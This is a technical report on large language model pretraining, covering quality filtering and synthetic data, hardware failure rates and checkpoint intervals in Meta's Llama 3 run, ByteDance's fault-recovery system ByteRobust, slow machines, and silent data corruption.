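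Sedova and colleagues varied the strictness of a quality filter on web pages. The top 1% of their sample contained only 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, the best model that used this top 1% had a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for the best model that used pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The top 1% gave worse results because the model had seen those pages too often. When every filter kept the same amount of text, the strictest filter always performed best.

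These models had only about 100 million parameters, so a strict filter can leave even a small model short of text if the run is long enough. With a sample ten times as large, a stricter filter that kept the 95th to 99th percentiles outperformed the looser one throughout training. The right filter therefore depends on the length of the run and how much text remains after filtering. Large models run short mainly because developers train them on more tokens.

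The effect of adding data also depends on model capacity. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order to a sample of ordinary pages. This hurt a 15-million-parameter model. But a 330-million-parameter model, trained for long enough, did better when they added two parts scrambled text to each part ordinary text than when they used the ordinary text alone. Scrambled pages still show which words tend to occur together.

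A 1-billion-parameter model trained on an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens needed about one pass to beat a model trained on a filtered version. It needed three passes for 2 billion tokens and ten for 10 billion. Larger collections require bigger models before training on unfiltered text works better, which is why Mohri and colleagues' estimate of the compute needed for the whole web is as high as 10³⁰ FLOPs. They also found little false text on the subjects they checked, and expect that such text would do more harm than junk.

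*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a 2025 paper on quality filtering, similarly advises using a small, high-quality collection mainly to train a filter that removes bad pages from a large corpus, because the collection itself is too uniform to train on.

### What synthetic text adds

A model can produce synthetic pretraining data by rephrasing an existing page, turning it into questions and answers, or writing something new, such as a textbook chapter. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared these forms at Meta by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

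Models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone, at the larger data budgets. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web pages. Training on textbook-style text alone was clearly worse, and a mixture containing one-third textbook-style text did better than web pages alone only after about 20 billion tokens.

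The web pages in this comparison were unfiltered, so a developer who already filters would gain less. Rewriting a messy page in the style of Wikipedia has some of the same effect as filtering. Multiplying the 5 to 10 times gain by Patel and Han's 12 times gain from better corpora would therefore count some of the improvement twice.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a system for producing synthetic data. It reports training up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data, but only 2.7 times faster than on Nemotron-Synth, an earlier synthetic dataset. The second figure is the better guide to recent progress in making synthetic data because Nemotron-Synth is a stronger baseline, although the figure comes from the developers' own tests.

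The best share of synthetic text is unsettled. Kang and colleagues put it at about 30% for rephrased text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested shares from 10% to 90% and got the best benchmark scores at 60% to 80%, where the average rose from 13.8 to 16.8. The results may differ partly because Kang and colleagues measured loss on existing text collections, which favours models trained on similar text, rather than benchmark scores. The 2026 study still found original web pages essential for common sense and variety of language.

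Using a more capable model to write synthetic data helps only up to a point. In Kang and colleagues' tests, text from an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter model. Text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than text from the 8-billion-parameter one, and its encyclopedic-style rewrites were worse. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also found that the gains eventually stop growing as the writing model improves.

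Synthetic text therefore adds little compute to a large training run. A 7-billion-parameter model that reads a page and writes a new version of the same length uses about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per new token. That is nearly five times the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model on the token, but about 1% of the compute needed to train Llama 3 405B on it.

It is less clear whether larger models gain more or less from synthetic text. Kang and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that larger models tolerate a smaller share of it. But in the *megadocs* experiments, which started from only 200 million tokens of real text, synthetic text reduced loss by at least 0.06 more for models with 1.5 billion parameters than for models with 300 million. Synthetic text may help large models most when real text is scarce, but neither study used models close to frontier size.

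Researchers have also worried about model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety and accuracy. Kang and colleagues found no such decline with rephrased text, but their results for textbook-style text partly matched what model collapse predicts. A rephrased page keeps the facts and much of the variety of its source, whereas a newly written chapter depends on what the writing model already knows. They tested only one generation of synthetic data, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when each new model trains partly on web text written by the last.

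## Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs: what failures cost a training run

Most public estimates of compute lost to hardware failures start from the Llama 3 405B training run. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of pretraining in 2024, or one every 2.8 hours, yet the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

### What stopped the run

Meta planned 47 of the interruptions, for work such as firmware upgrades and changes to the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 18 causes, which fall into these groups:

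| Cause | Unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 |
| Other GPU faults | 48 |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 |
| Other server parts | 21 |
| Communication timeouts, cause unknown | 7 |
| Total | 419 |

High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor in the GPU package and holds the GPU's share of the model. The other GPU faults include six cases of silent data corruption, in which a chip produced wrong numbers without raising an error.

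The counts are more reliable than the percentages printed beside them. The paper gives faulty GPUs a share of 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The percentage is almost certainly wrong, because the counts add up to exactly 419 and the printed percentages add up to only about 95%. The error also lowers the paper's share for all GPU problems, which is printed as 58.7% but is 64% by count.

Meta has also given several figures for the share of unexpected interruptions caused by hardware. The Llama 3 paper puts it at about 78%, Quirk and colleagues at more than 70%, and Meta (2025), in a post about keeping its AI hardware reliable, at over 66%. The share depends on what counts as hardware. It is 69% for GPUs and other server parts, 77% if the network is included, and 85% if unplanned server maintenance is included as well.

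CPUs caused only two interruptions, although the run used about 4,100 of them, two in each eight-GPU server. Per chip, GPUs stopped the run more than 30 times as often. Meta's 2025 post suggests that accelerators such as GPUs may be less reliable than CPUs because they are more complex and engineers have less information about their condition.

The planned stops came nearly once a day. *TrainMover* (2024) explains that the newest training hardware needs frequent bug fixes, security patches and driver updates. Meta updates a few servers at a time, according to Epoch AI, but the job still has to stop because synchronous training needs all of its servers to run matching software. Meta (2024) calls large generative AI jobs very sensitive to interruptions.

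Software handled nearly all of these events. Only three times in the 54 days did engineers have to intervene significantly by hand.

Some hardware problems don't appear in the count of interruptions because they slow a run without stopping it. Meta built tools to find GPUs that still worked but slowed down the others. Throughput also varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat affected how fast the GPUs ran. These losses lower utilization but don't change effective training time.

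### From 419 interruptions to 50,000 GPU-hours

Epoch AI's estimate of about 50,000 GPU-hours per interruption comes from the following calculation:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours = 21.2 million GPU-hours

21.2 million ÷ 419 = 50,700 GPU-hours per interruption

For the whole cluster, that is an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours.

The average number of GPU-hours between interruptions depends on which events are counted. Including the planned stops lowers it to about 45,600, while counting only the 268 GPU faults raises it to about 79,000, or nine years of running per GPU. *TrainMover* gives 2.7 hours between failures for Llama 3, which is closer to the interval for all 466 interruptions than to the interval for unexpected interruptions alone.

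With 419 events, chance alone would move the estimate by only about 5%. The bigger uncertainty is whether other clusters fail at the same rate. The estimate also assumes that all 16,384 GPUs ran throughout. Meta describes the run as using "up to" 16,000 GPUs and lists one configuration with 8,192. If the smaller configuration ran for part of the 54 days, the true figure is below 50,000 GPU-hours per interruption.

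### How often to save a checkpoint

The best interval between checkpoints balances the time spent saving against the work repeated after a failure. Epoch AI writes the share of time lost as

L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

Here t is the time between checkpoints, c is how long training pauses to save one, g is the number of GPUs, and λ is the hourly failure rate of each GPU. The term c/t is the share of time spent saving. The cluster has gλ failures per hour, and each is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so it destroys t/2 of work on average. Multiplying the two gives gλt/2, the share of time spent on work that failures destroy.

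To find the best interval, set the derivative to zero:

dL/dt = −c/t² + gλ/2 = 0

t = √(2c/(gλ))

At this interval, the run loses as much time to saving as to repeated work, and the total is

L = √(2cgλ)

Epoch AI found after deriving the formula that Young had published an equivalent one in 1974, long before anyone trained models on GPUs.

For Llama 3, the inputs are as follows:

- A checkpoint holds three numbers for each of the 405 billion parameters, at four bytes per number, or 4,860 gigabytes in all. Meta's storage system can sustain 2 terabytes per second, so c is 2.43 seconds.
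- With g at 16,384 and λ at one failure per 50,000 hours, gλ is 0.33 failures per hour, or one every 183 minutes.

The best interval is then 231 seconds, or just under four minutes, and the run loses 2.1% of its time. Half of that goes to saving and half to repeating about two minutes of work after each failure.

| Time between checkpoints | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
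| 1 minute | 4.1% | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| 3.9 minutes | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 0.4% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% | 8.2% | 8.3% |

If a developer's checkpoint interval is twice or half the best one, the run loses only about half a percentage point more of its training time. If the interval is off by a factor of eight, the run loses six points more.

The formula is an approximation that works when failures are much rarer than checkpoints, as they are here. Epoch AI also gives an exact version, which accounts for a second failure before the run has recovered the work lost to the first. For Llama 3's inputs, the two versions differ by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

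The square root in the formula limits the benefit of faster saving. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes the training of Ling-1T, an open model with a trillion parameters. Its developers cut the time to save a checkpoint from 269 seconds to 30, a factor of nine, but the share of training time spent saving fell only from 2.43% to 0.82%, a factor of three. The formula predicts this drop for a developer who keeps adjusting the interval. When saves become nine times faster, the best interval between them is a third as long, so the time spent saving and the repeated work both fall by a factor of three.

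Ling-1T's developers calculated a checkpoint interval of 48 minutes, compared with Llama 3's four. If each save takes 30 seconds, 48 minutes is the best interval for a job that fails about every 38 hours. On a cluster that fails every three hours, it would waste about 14% of the time.

### Why Llama 3 probably lost more than 2.1%

Meta reports effective training time only as "higher than 90%", so the loss could have been anywhere below 10%. But a run that lost 2% would normally be described as better than 95%, so the actual loss was probably well above the formula's estimate.

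The formula leaves out the time between a failure and the moment training restarts. Someone, or more often a program, has to notice the failure, find the broken server, replace it, reconnect the GPUs and load the last checkpoint. If this takes R on average, the loss becomes

L(t) = c/t + gλ(t/2 + R)

R doesn't depend on how often the run saves, so the best interval is still about four minutes.

Epoch AI estimates that loading the Llama 3 checkpoint took about five minutes. The estimate assumes that each of the 128 groups of GPUs reads its own copy of the 4,860-gigabyte checkpoint through the same 2-terabyte-per-second storage system. Losing five minutes out of every 183 adds 2.7 percentage points, bringing the total loss to 4.8%.

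Loading is only one of the steps. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, timed the others on Meta's later clusters:

- Finding a replacement takes up to five minutes if the job hands back all its GPUs and asks for a new set. Keeping a few GPUs on standby makes this much shorter.
- Re-establishing the connections between GPUs takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs.
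- The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the software has to compile code and load the next batches of text.

Noticing the failure also takes time. When a link between two GPUs in a server breaks, a memory operation usually hangs without a clear error code, so Meta's software has to wait a while before it can detect that something is wrong.

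For a newer Meta cluster, Quirk and colleagues give planning figures of 60 seconds to detect a fault and six minutes to restart the job. At Llama 3's failure rate, those seven minutes per failure would take up 3.8% of training time and bring the total time lost to 5.9%.

The run would have lost 10% of its time if recoveries had averaged about 15 minutes. That is possible, since restarts on Meta's older research clusters took 5 to 20 minutes. Less frequent checkpoints could also produce a loss that large. The four-minute checkpoint interval is Epoch AI's calculation, and Meta has not published the one it used. If Meta saved every half hour, repeated work alone would have taken up 8% of the run's time. The planned stops also took time, but 47 recoveries of five minutes each add up to only 0.3% of the 54 days.

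The 90% figure at least rules out very slow restarts. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* describes a job at Meta that took 51 minutes to start, including 30 minutes to compile the model. The same paper calculates that a 51-minute start would be only 0.2% of a three-week language model run, which is correct if the run starts once. Llama 3 stopped 466 times in 54 days, so restarts of 51 minutes each would have taken 31% of the time.

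Recovery also matters more as clusters grow. With four times as many GPUs and everything else unchanged, the 2.1% lost to saving and repeated work would double, because it is proportional to the square root of g, while the time lost to recovery would quadruple. Developers of bigger clusters therefore have more to gain from recovering faster, for example by finding the faulty machine sooner, than from saving faster.

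### Meta's research clusters

Meta's paper *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* reports much higher failure rates on two of the research clusters where Meta trained its large models before Llama 3. One cluster had 16,000 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100, and the other had 8,000. The study covers 11 months and 150 million GPU-hours. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood comments on the paper in a piece of the same title.

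Jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours on average between failures. For a job on 16,384 GPUs, the study projects 1.8 hours. That is longer than one would expect, because a job with 16 times as many GPUs should fail 16 times as often, or about every half hour.

The 7.9-hour figure and the projection don't scale in proportion because they come from different failure rates. The 7.9 hours was measured on 1,024-GPU jobs. Lockwood converts it to one failure per server every 42 days, close to the 47.7 days the study measured for jobs on a single eight-GPU server. Measured failures therefore scale roughly in proportion to the number of GPUs between 8 and 1,024. The projection corresponds to an average of one failure per server every 154 days.

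| Job | Time between failures | Failures per 1,000 servers a day | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research clusters, 8 GPUs | 47.7 days | 21 | 9,200 |
| Research clusters, 1,024 GPUs | 7.9 hours | 24 | 8,100 |
| Research clusters, 16,384 GPUs (projected) | 1.8 hours | 6.5 | 29,500 |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 3.8 | 50,700 |

The lower, projected rate is probably the better guide to big training runs. Jobs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs in the larger cluster had an average effective training time of over 90%, assuming they saved a checkpoint every hour. Each failure would then destroy half an hour of work on average. This lost work alone would take up 13% to 25% of the time at the rate measured for 1,024-GPU jobs, but 3% to 7% at the projected rate, which leaves some room for restarts.

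One job that kept restarting automatically and failed 35 times may have distorted the 1,024-GPU figure. But this can't be the full explanation, because jobs on single servers failed at nearly the same rate per server.

*TrainMover* quotes the 7.9 hours and Llama 3's 2.7 hours one after the other, but the figures come from different hardware as well as different job sizes. Llama 3 used 16 times as many GPUs, and it ran on newer chips in production clusters that Meta had designed for greater reliability. Its failure rate, only three times as high, therefore reflects both the larger job and the better-run hardware.

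Failure rates can differ even between clusters of the same design. Meta replaced GPUs in the larger research cluster at about three times the rate of the smaller one. The study suggests that heavier workloads wore them out faster. Lockwood finds this unconvincing and asks whether the larger cluster had simply been in service longer. Either way, the figure of 50,000 GPU-hours comes from one cluster over 54 days and is not a constant of the H100.

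The study also estimates that saving every five minutes would raise effective training time to 93%. Epoch AI's formula gives the same result for a 16,384-GPU job that fails every 1.8 hours and takes five minutes to restart, if saving takes no time. Lockwood objects to that last condition because, if it were true, a developer could save continuously and never repeat any work. The best interval depends on c, the time each save takes, so developers can't choose an interval from an estimate that sets c to zero.

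On a shared cluster, failures also delay other users' jobs. When a large job restarts, the scheduler may stop smaller jobs to make room for it. One job that failed 35 times caused 548 such stops, affecting more than 7,000 GPUs. These stops accounted for 16% of the capacity that the research clusters lost to hardware failures. Losses measured for a single run such as Llama 3 don't include them.

Many failures came from a small number of bad servers. Meta removed servers with a history of errors, repair tickets and failed jobs. After that, 4% of jobs on 512 or more GPUs failed, down from 14%.

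Meta has since used the same approach in production. Salpekar and colleagues report that a later pretraining job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, a rate about 40% lower than Llama 3's. Faulty GPU processors caused only 7% of the interruptions, which Salpekar and colleagues credit to fixing specific faults and quickly isolating faulty GPUs. High-bandwidth memory became the most common cause, at 23%.

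This job used twice as many GPUs as Llama 3 and was interrupted somewhat more often, about every 2.6 hours, but it still spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. Saving, repeated work and recovery together therefore took no more than about eight minutes per interruption. The hardest cases were numerical errors, including silent data corruption. They caused 37 interruptions, and engineers traced them all to seven servers, but finding the cause took from several hours to several days.

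## ByteDance's training clusters: finding the faulty machine

After a failure, a training run can't restart safely until a person or a program identifies the faulty machine. On a cluster of 9,600 GPUs, each hour of searching wastes 9,600 GPU-hours. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built a system called ByteRobust to shorten the search. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes the system's design and its use in two large pretraining runs.

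### Why one broken GPU is hard to find

ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents over three months, across 778,135 training jobs of all sizes. About 72% came with a clear sign, such as an error message. In another 17%, engineers stopped the job themselves to change code or data. In the remaining 11%, the job hung, slowed down or produced invalid numbers, with no indication of the cause.

A failure with a clear error message takes about a minute to notice and 2 to 15 minutes to trace. One hang took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose.

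Hangs are hard to trace because every machine shows the same symptom. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mycroft*, give the example of GPUs that pass data around a ring. If one GPU sends its data late, each GPU after it has to wait, and the delay can reach the whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds. In one real case, a GPU became defective and all the others got stuck almost at once, without printing an error. The job failed ten minutes later, when the communication software reached its time limit. Engineers couldn't reproduce the fault until they had trained GPT-2 on several machines for more than six hours.

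Mycroft, a tracing tool used at ByteDance, records how much data each GPU has prepared, sent and confirmed, which shows where progress stopped first. It detects a problem within 15 seconds in 90% of cases, but finds the responsible GPU within 20 seconds in only 60%.

### What ByteRobust does after a failure

ByteRobust checks the machines while training continues. It detects a lost GPU in about 10 seconds and a dead network card in about 30. Without these checks, the job would usually hang for about ten minutes before timing out. ByteRobust also monitors the run for warning signs, such as a fivefold jump in the loss or ten minutes without network traffic.

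If a check points clearly to one machine, ByteRobust removes it and restarts the job. Network faults often clear up without help, so it waits for repeated alerts before acting on them. If training crashes and the cause is unclear, it works through these steps until training runs again:

1. Test the GPUs and the connections between them, and remove any machine that fails.
2. If every machine passes, restart in case the fault was temporary.
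3. If the job fails again, go back to the previous version of the training code.
4. If that doesn't help, rerun a reduced version of the job on small groups of machines to find the one that causes the fault.

Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine after a live check resolved 33% of failures. A restart alone resolved another 23%, without anyone finding the cause. Going back to older code resolved 9%, and the group reruns resolved 1%.

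The group reruns need only two rounds. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. ByteRobust first splits them into six groups of four consecutively numbered machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups them by the remainder after dividing each number by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both groups. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that the fault recurs in both rounds.

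When training hangs, ByteRobust compares what the processes on each machine are doing. Most healthy machines are at the same point in the program, so the others are suspects. ByteRobust finds the group of machines that the suspects belong to and removes the whole group before anyone knows the exact fault. In one case it removed six machines, and several days of testing showed that two of them had defective GPUs.

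A 9,600-GPU job typically loses eight machines this way, of which only one or two are faulty. Leaving seven healthy machines idle for three days wastes about 4,000 GPU-hours. Stopping the whole job to search for the faulty one would waste that much in 25 minutes.

ByteDance replaces the removed machines with standbys that have already passed their checks and loaded the software. It keeps enough standbys to cover 99% of cases, which is four for a job on 1,024 machines. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, restarting with standbys was up to 11 times as fast as resubmitting the whole job.

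ByteRobust also saves a checkpoint after every step, slowing training by less than 1%. Each machine keeps its part of the checkpoint in its own memory and sends a copy to a machine outside its group, so the data survives if ByteRobust removes the whole group.

### What the 97% figure includes

ByteDance used the system for two pretraining runs on 9,600 GPUs. One trained a dense model with more than 70 billion parameters, and the other a mixture-of-experts model with more than 200 billion.

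| | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 3 months | 1 month |
| Machine removed after a clear failure | 128 | 71 |
| Suspect group removed | 15 | 9 |
| Code rolled back | 12 | 14 |
| Planned change to code or data | 20 | 31 |
| Total incidents | 175 | 125 |
| GPU-hours per incident (calculated) | about 118,000 | about 55,000 |

An effective training time of up to 97% means about 65 hours were lost in three months, or about 22 minutes per incident for the dense model. The percentage is high partly because there were few incidents. Llama 3's training stopped more than twice as often as the dense model's, about once every 46,000 GPU-hours if planned stops are included.

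The mixture-of-experts model had a lower effective training time. ByteDance attributes this to custom code, which made training more efficient but also led to more rollbacks and restarts.

A comparison with ordinary stress tests gives better evidence that ByteRobust helps. ByteRobust resolved errors in CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, in 93 seconds on average, while the stress tests took 518 seconds and sometimes never found the cause. Problems with invalid numbers still took 71 minutes on average to resolve, and up to two hours.

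### Three servers and half the exclusions

Faulty machines matter even more on a small cluster with few spares. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers, each with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, that was used to train Solar Open, a Korean model with 102 billion parameters. Training jobs used 60 of the servers, leaving three spare.

Over 73 days and 224 training sessions, three servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a large job. Being left out doesn't always mean a server failed, because operators often gave a server a small job of its own when they suspected it was slow. None of the ten failures that Lablup could trace to a server through GPU error codes involved these three.

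Those ten failures were also spread unevenly across seven servers, one of which failed three times and another twice. If the failures had been random, the chance of any server failing three or more times would have been about 3%. This suggests that some servers were less reliable than others, although ten failures are too few to be sure.

The usual estimate of a cluster's failure rate assumes that failures are independent and that every chip is equally likely to fail. If three of 63 servers instead caused half the failures, each would fail 20 times as often as an ordinary server, and removing all three would double the time between failures. An average such as 50,000 GPU-hours per interruption could still be correct for the whole cluster, but it would be too low for the good servers and too high for the bad ones. Meta's research clusters had a similar pattern, and removing the worst servers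 greatly reduced the share of large jobs that failed.

Failures can also coincide. Lablup counted 21 server failures in 14 stoppages. ByteDance's formula for the number of standbys assumes that machines fail independently, so it would underestimate how many are needed on a cluster like the one Lablup studied. ByteDance's tests include a switch failure that takes out 32 machines at once, far more than its four standbys can replace.

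### Automatic retries

Lablup's software can restart a failed job automatically after about ten minutes. Lablup reports that training resumed in 33.3% of automatic retry sequences (4 of 12), 2.7 times the 12.5% rate for sessions that people started by hand (13 of 104). These rates aren't comparable, because a sequence contains several attempts and a manual session is just one. The 12 sequences included 61 retries, so about 7% of individual retries succeeded, a lower rate than for manual starts.

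Retries have a clearer advantage at night and on weekends. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when they worked and 3.3 hours for manual recovery, which once took 53 hours. But the 1.9-hour figure comes from only four cases, which may have been the easier ones to fix.

Restarting doesn't help if the cause is still there. One job failed 30 times in a row. In another case, replacement hardware lacked a valid software licence, so the cluster couldn't supply the 60 servers the job needed, and retries failed for hours. ByteRobust's rollbacks and group reruns are meant for cases where restarting isn't enough.

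### Machines that slow down without stopping

A GPU can slow down but keep working, and in synchronous training the other GPUs have to wait for it. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on 4,096 GPUs at Tencent in which many steps took more than twice as long as expected. The slowdowns wasted 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of the job's compute. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job of that size and length would have crashed about seven times. Together, those crashes would have wasted as much compute only if each had stopped the job for about 50 minutes.

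*Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) found several causes of slowdowns on Amazon's clusters. A GPU at 77°C ran at 1.38 GHz, while cooler ones ran at 1.93 GHz. In another case, a network adapter failed and the software sent its traffic through another GPU's adapter, which kept the job running but lengthened each step from 8.4 to 8.7 seconds. Standard health checks missed such problems because the checks are short and mainly test whether the parts work at all.

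Restarting to remove a slow machine isn't always worthwhile. If a restart takes ten minutes, removing a machine that slows the job by 10% saves time only if the slowdown would have lasted more than 100 minutes. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion. A 10% slowdown of that length loses only about seven minutes, so it is better to wait. A failing part can stay slow for much longer. Amazon's system waits for the next checkpoint if the slowdown is about 10% and restarts immediately if it is 20% or more.

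Another option is to route data around a slow connection. Ferrero and colleagues' software does this during training, and in simulations it made training up to five times as fast as with fixed routes. They have tested the whole system on real hardware with only eight GPUs.

After Amazon introduced better monitoring and tests, the average step time fell from 17 seconds to 10. In a comparison of different sets of checks, the average time between failures rose from 6.6 hours to 16.7, and utilization rose from 5% to 17%. But 17% is less than half of Llama 3's utilization, so these improvements would help a better-run cluster less.

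Finding slow machines also produces false alarms. Amazon's detector wrongly flagged 12.4% of healthy machines and missed 7.8% of slow ones. If 10 machines in a cluster of 1,000 were slow, it would flag about nine of them along with 123 healthy ones. This is why Amazon tests flagged machines for an hour or two before deciding whether to repair them.

Software can also cause slow steps. Lablup cites a study in which slow workers wasted 10.4% of GPU-hours, mainly because the software divided the work unevenly or paused to clear memory. Effective training time figures such as ByteDance's 97% don't reflect losses from slow steps, whatever their cause.

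### How a wrong number spreads

Silent data corruption can harm a training run without stopping or slowing it. Error-correcting memory fixes most flipped bits in stored data, but it can't detect mistakes in calculations.

The damage depends on which bit is wrong. Many models train in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format in which one bit gives a number's sign, eight set its scale and seven set its digits. An error in one digit bit changes the number by at most half, but an error in one scale bit can multiply it by 65,536 or more. Suppose Llama 3's 128 groups of GPUs are averaging a gradient, and one group's value for an entry is 65,536 times too large. If the other groups have the correct value, the average is still about 513 times too large. All the GPUs then apply the same wrong update, so comparing their copies of the model won't reveal the error.

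A faulty calculation can also produce NaN ("not a number"), which marks an invalid result. Any average that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one bad GPU can make the whole update invalid.

Meta attributed six Llama 3 interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Both figures include only errors that engineers noticed. ByteDance found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of cases, so the company also has each machine run a small model on fixed inputs and checks that the outputs match exactly.

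Ma and colleagues studied 15 servers that a cloud provider had taken out of use because of silent errors. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one. In one test, three of the faulty servers made no errors, while the worst got 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation wrong. Errors often came in bursts, so a short test could easily miss them.

When researchers reset the faulty server's parameters after every step, the error in its gradient never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's size. Without resets, the loss during pretraining stayed close to normal, but the parameters drifted away from those on the healthy server. Fine-tuning on some faulty servers caused sudden jumps in the loss and in some cases ruined the model.

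### Which faults damage a model

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of errors. They simulated defects in the circuits of an H100 to see what errors they produce, then inserted those errors into 7,664 training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 million or 355 million parameters. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which was faulty.

Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the model and number format, finished with normal quality, meaning perplexity (a measure based on the loss) within 1% of a run without faults. The results for the smaller model were:

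| Number format | Normal quality | Changed quality | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because almost all the FP8 runs that finished were normal, but FP8 also had the most crashes. Developers might still prefer this pattern, since they can recover from a crash with a checkpoint but may not notice a damaged model until much later.

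The damage depended mainly on these factors:

- **How often the fault occurred.** Faults in up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, while damage appeared when they affected 5% or more.
- **When it began.** Faults that started early in training did more harm.
- **Which calculation it affected.** Errors in the forward pass, or in the gradients passed back from layer to layer, caused crashes in about 60% of runs at some fault rates. Errors in the final gradients for the parameters did little harm, because averaging across GPUs and over successive steps diluted them.

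Some models with nearly normal perplexity still did worse on tests of reading and reasoning, so a normal loss doesn't prove that a run is undamaged.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that errors in the forward pass were mostly harmless and nearly all the damage came from errors in the backward pass. They changed individual bits in matrix multiplications on a single GPU, whereas Tyagi and colleagues often corrupted whole blocks of numbers, which may explain why their results differ. Neither study used a model larger than 1.3 billion parameters, so it is unclear which result applies to frontier training.

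Altenbernd and colleagues suggest repeating the latest step whenever the update looks suspicious. This takes seconds and avoids a full restart, and it worked for the occasional faults they tested. It probably wouldn't help with a chip that produces the same error every time.

### Bugs that look like hardware faults

Software can also produce wrong numbers on healthy chips. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, gives an example from GPT-4's early training, based on a conversation with an unnamed person. OpenAI reportedly summed gradients in FP16, which becomes less precise as numbers grow. If a program adds 1 to a total 10,000 times in FP16, the total stops at 2,048 because the next number the format can represent is 2,050. When many small gradients are added to a large total, most of them can be lost in the same way.

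The same notes include rumours about two other models, both mixtures of experts, in which a router decides which part of the model processes each token. In Llama 4, the router's choice for one token reportedly depended on later tokens. In Gemini 2 Pro, later tokens could reportedly cause the model to skip earlier ones. Either flaw would let a model use information during training that it doesn't have when generating text, and replacing a machine wouldn't fix it.

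Running the same calculation on another machine can help distinguish a hardware fault from a problem in the code or data. If the result changes, the hardware is probably at fault, but if every machine gives the same wrong result, the cause is more likely the code or the data. ByteRobust and Amazon's system mostly look for machines that behave differently from the rest, so they can easily miss a bug that affects all machines equally.

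Symptoms alone are a poor guide to the cause of a failure. In one month of ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, user code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses, a type of crash that faulty GPU memory can also cause. Hardware or other infrastructure caused 21 of 26 hangs and three of the four cases of NaN. Lablup considers it an unsolved problem to tell automatically whether a failing low-precision run has a software bug, too little numerical precision or a defective chip.

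## Meta's Prometheus cluster: failure rates in the first year of new hardware

Early in the deployment of Prometheus, Meta's largest AI cluster, interruptions occurred about once every 190 GPU-hours. By the time Meta trained its Muse Wonder models there, the rate had fallen to about one every 47,000 GPU-hours, close to the Llama 3 figure.

Prometheus is in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), Meta's own account, describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings, with about a million planned. The network joining the buildings carries 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions, according to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026). Meta's Muse Wonder model came out in October 2026 and is close to the frontier. Its stronger version scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, according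 to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

### Converting the rates

Some of Meta's figures are daily interruptions per 8,000 GPUs, and others are GPU-hours per interruption. Since 8,000 GPUs run for 192,000 GPU-hours a day, the conversion is

GPU-hours per interruption = 192,000 ÷ interruptions per day

The daily Prometheus figures below come from *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta* ("Tens of thousands of Nvidia accelerators sit idle in Meta's supercluster"), ServerNews' Russian summary of Meta's post. Lee and colleagues give the GPU-hours for Muse Wonder and the period after it.

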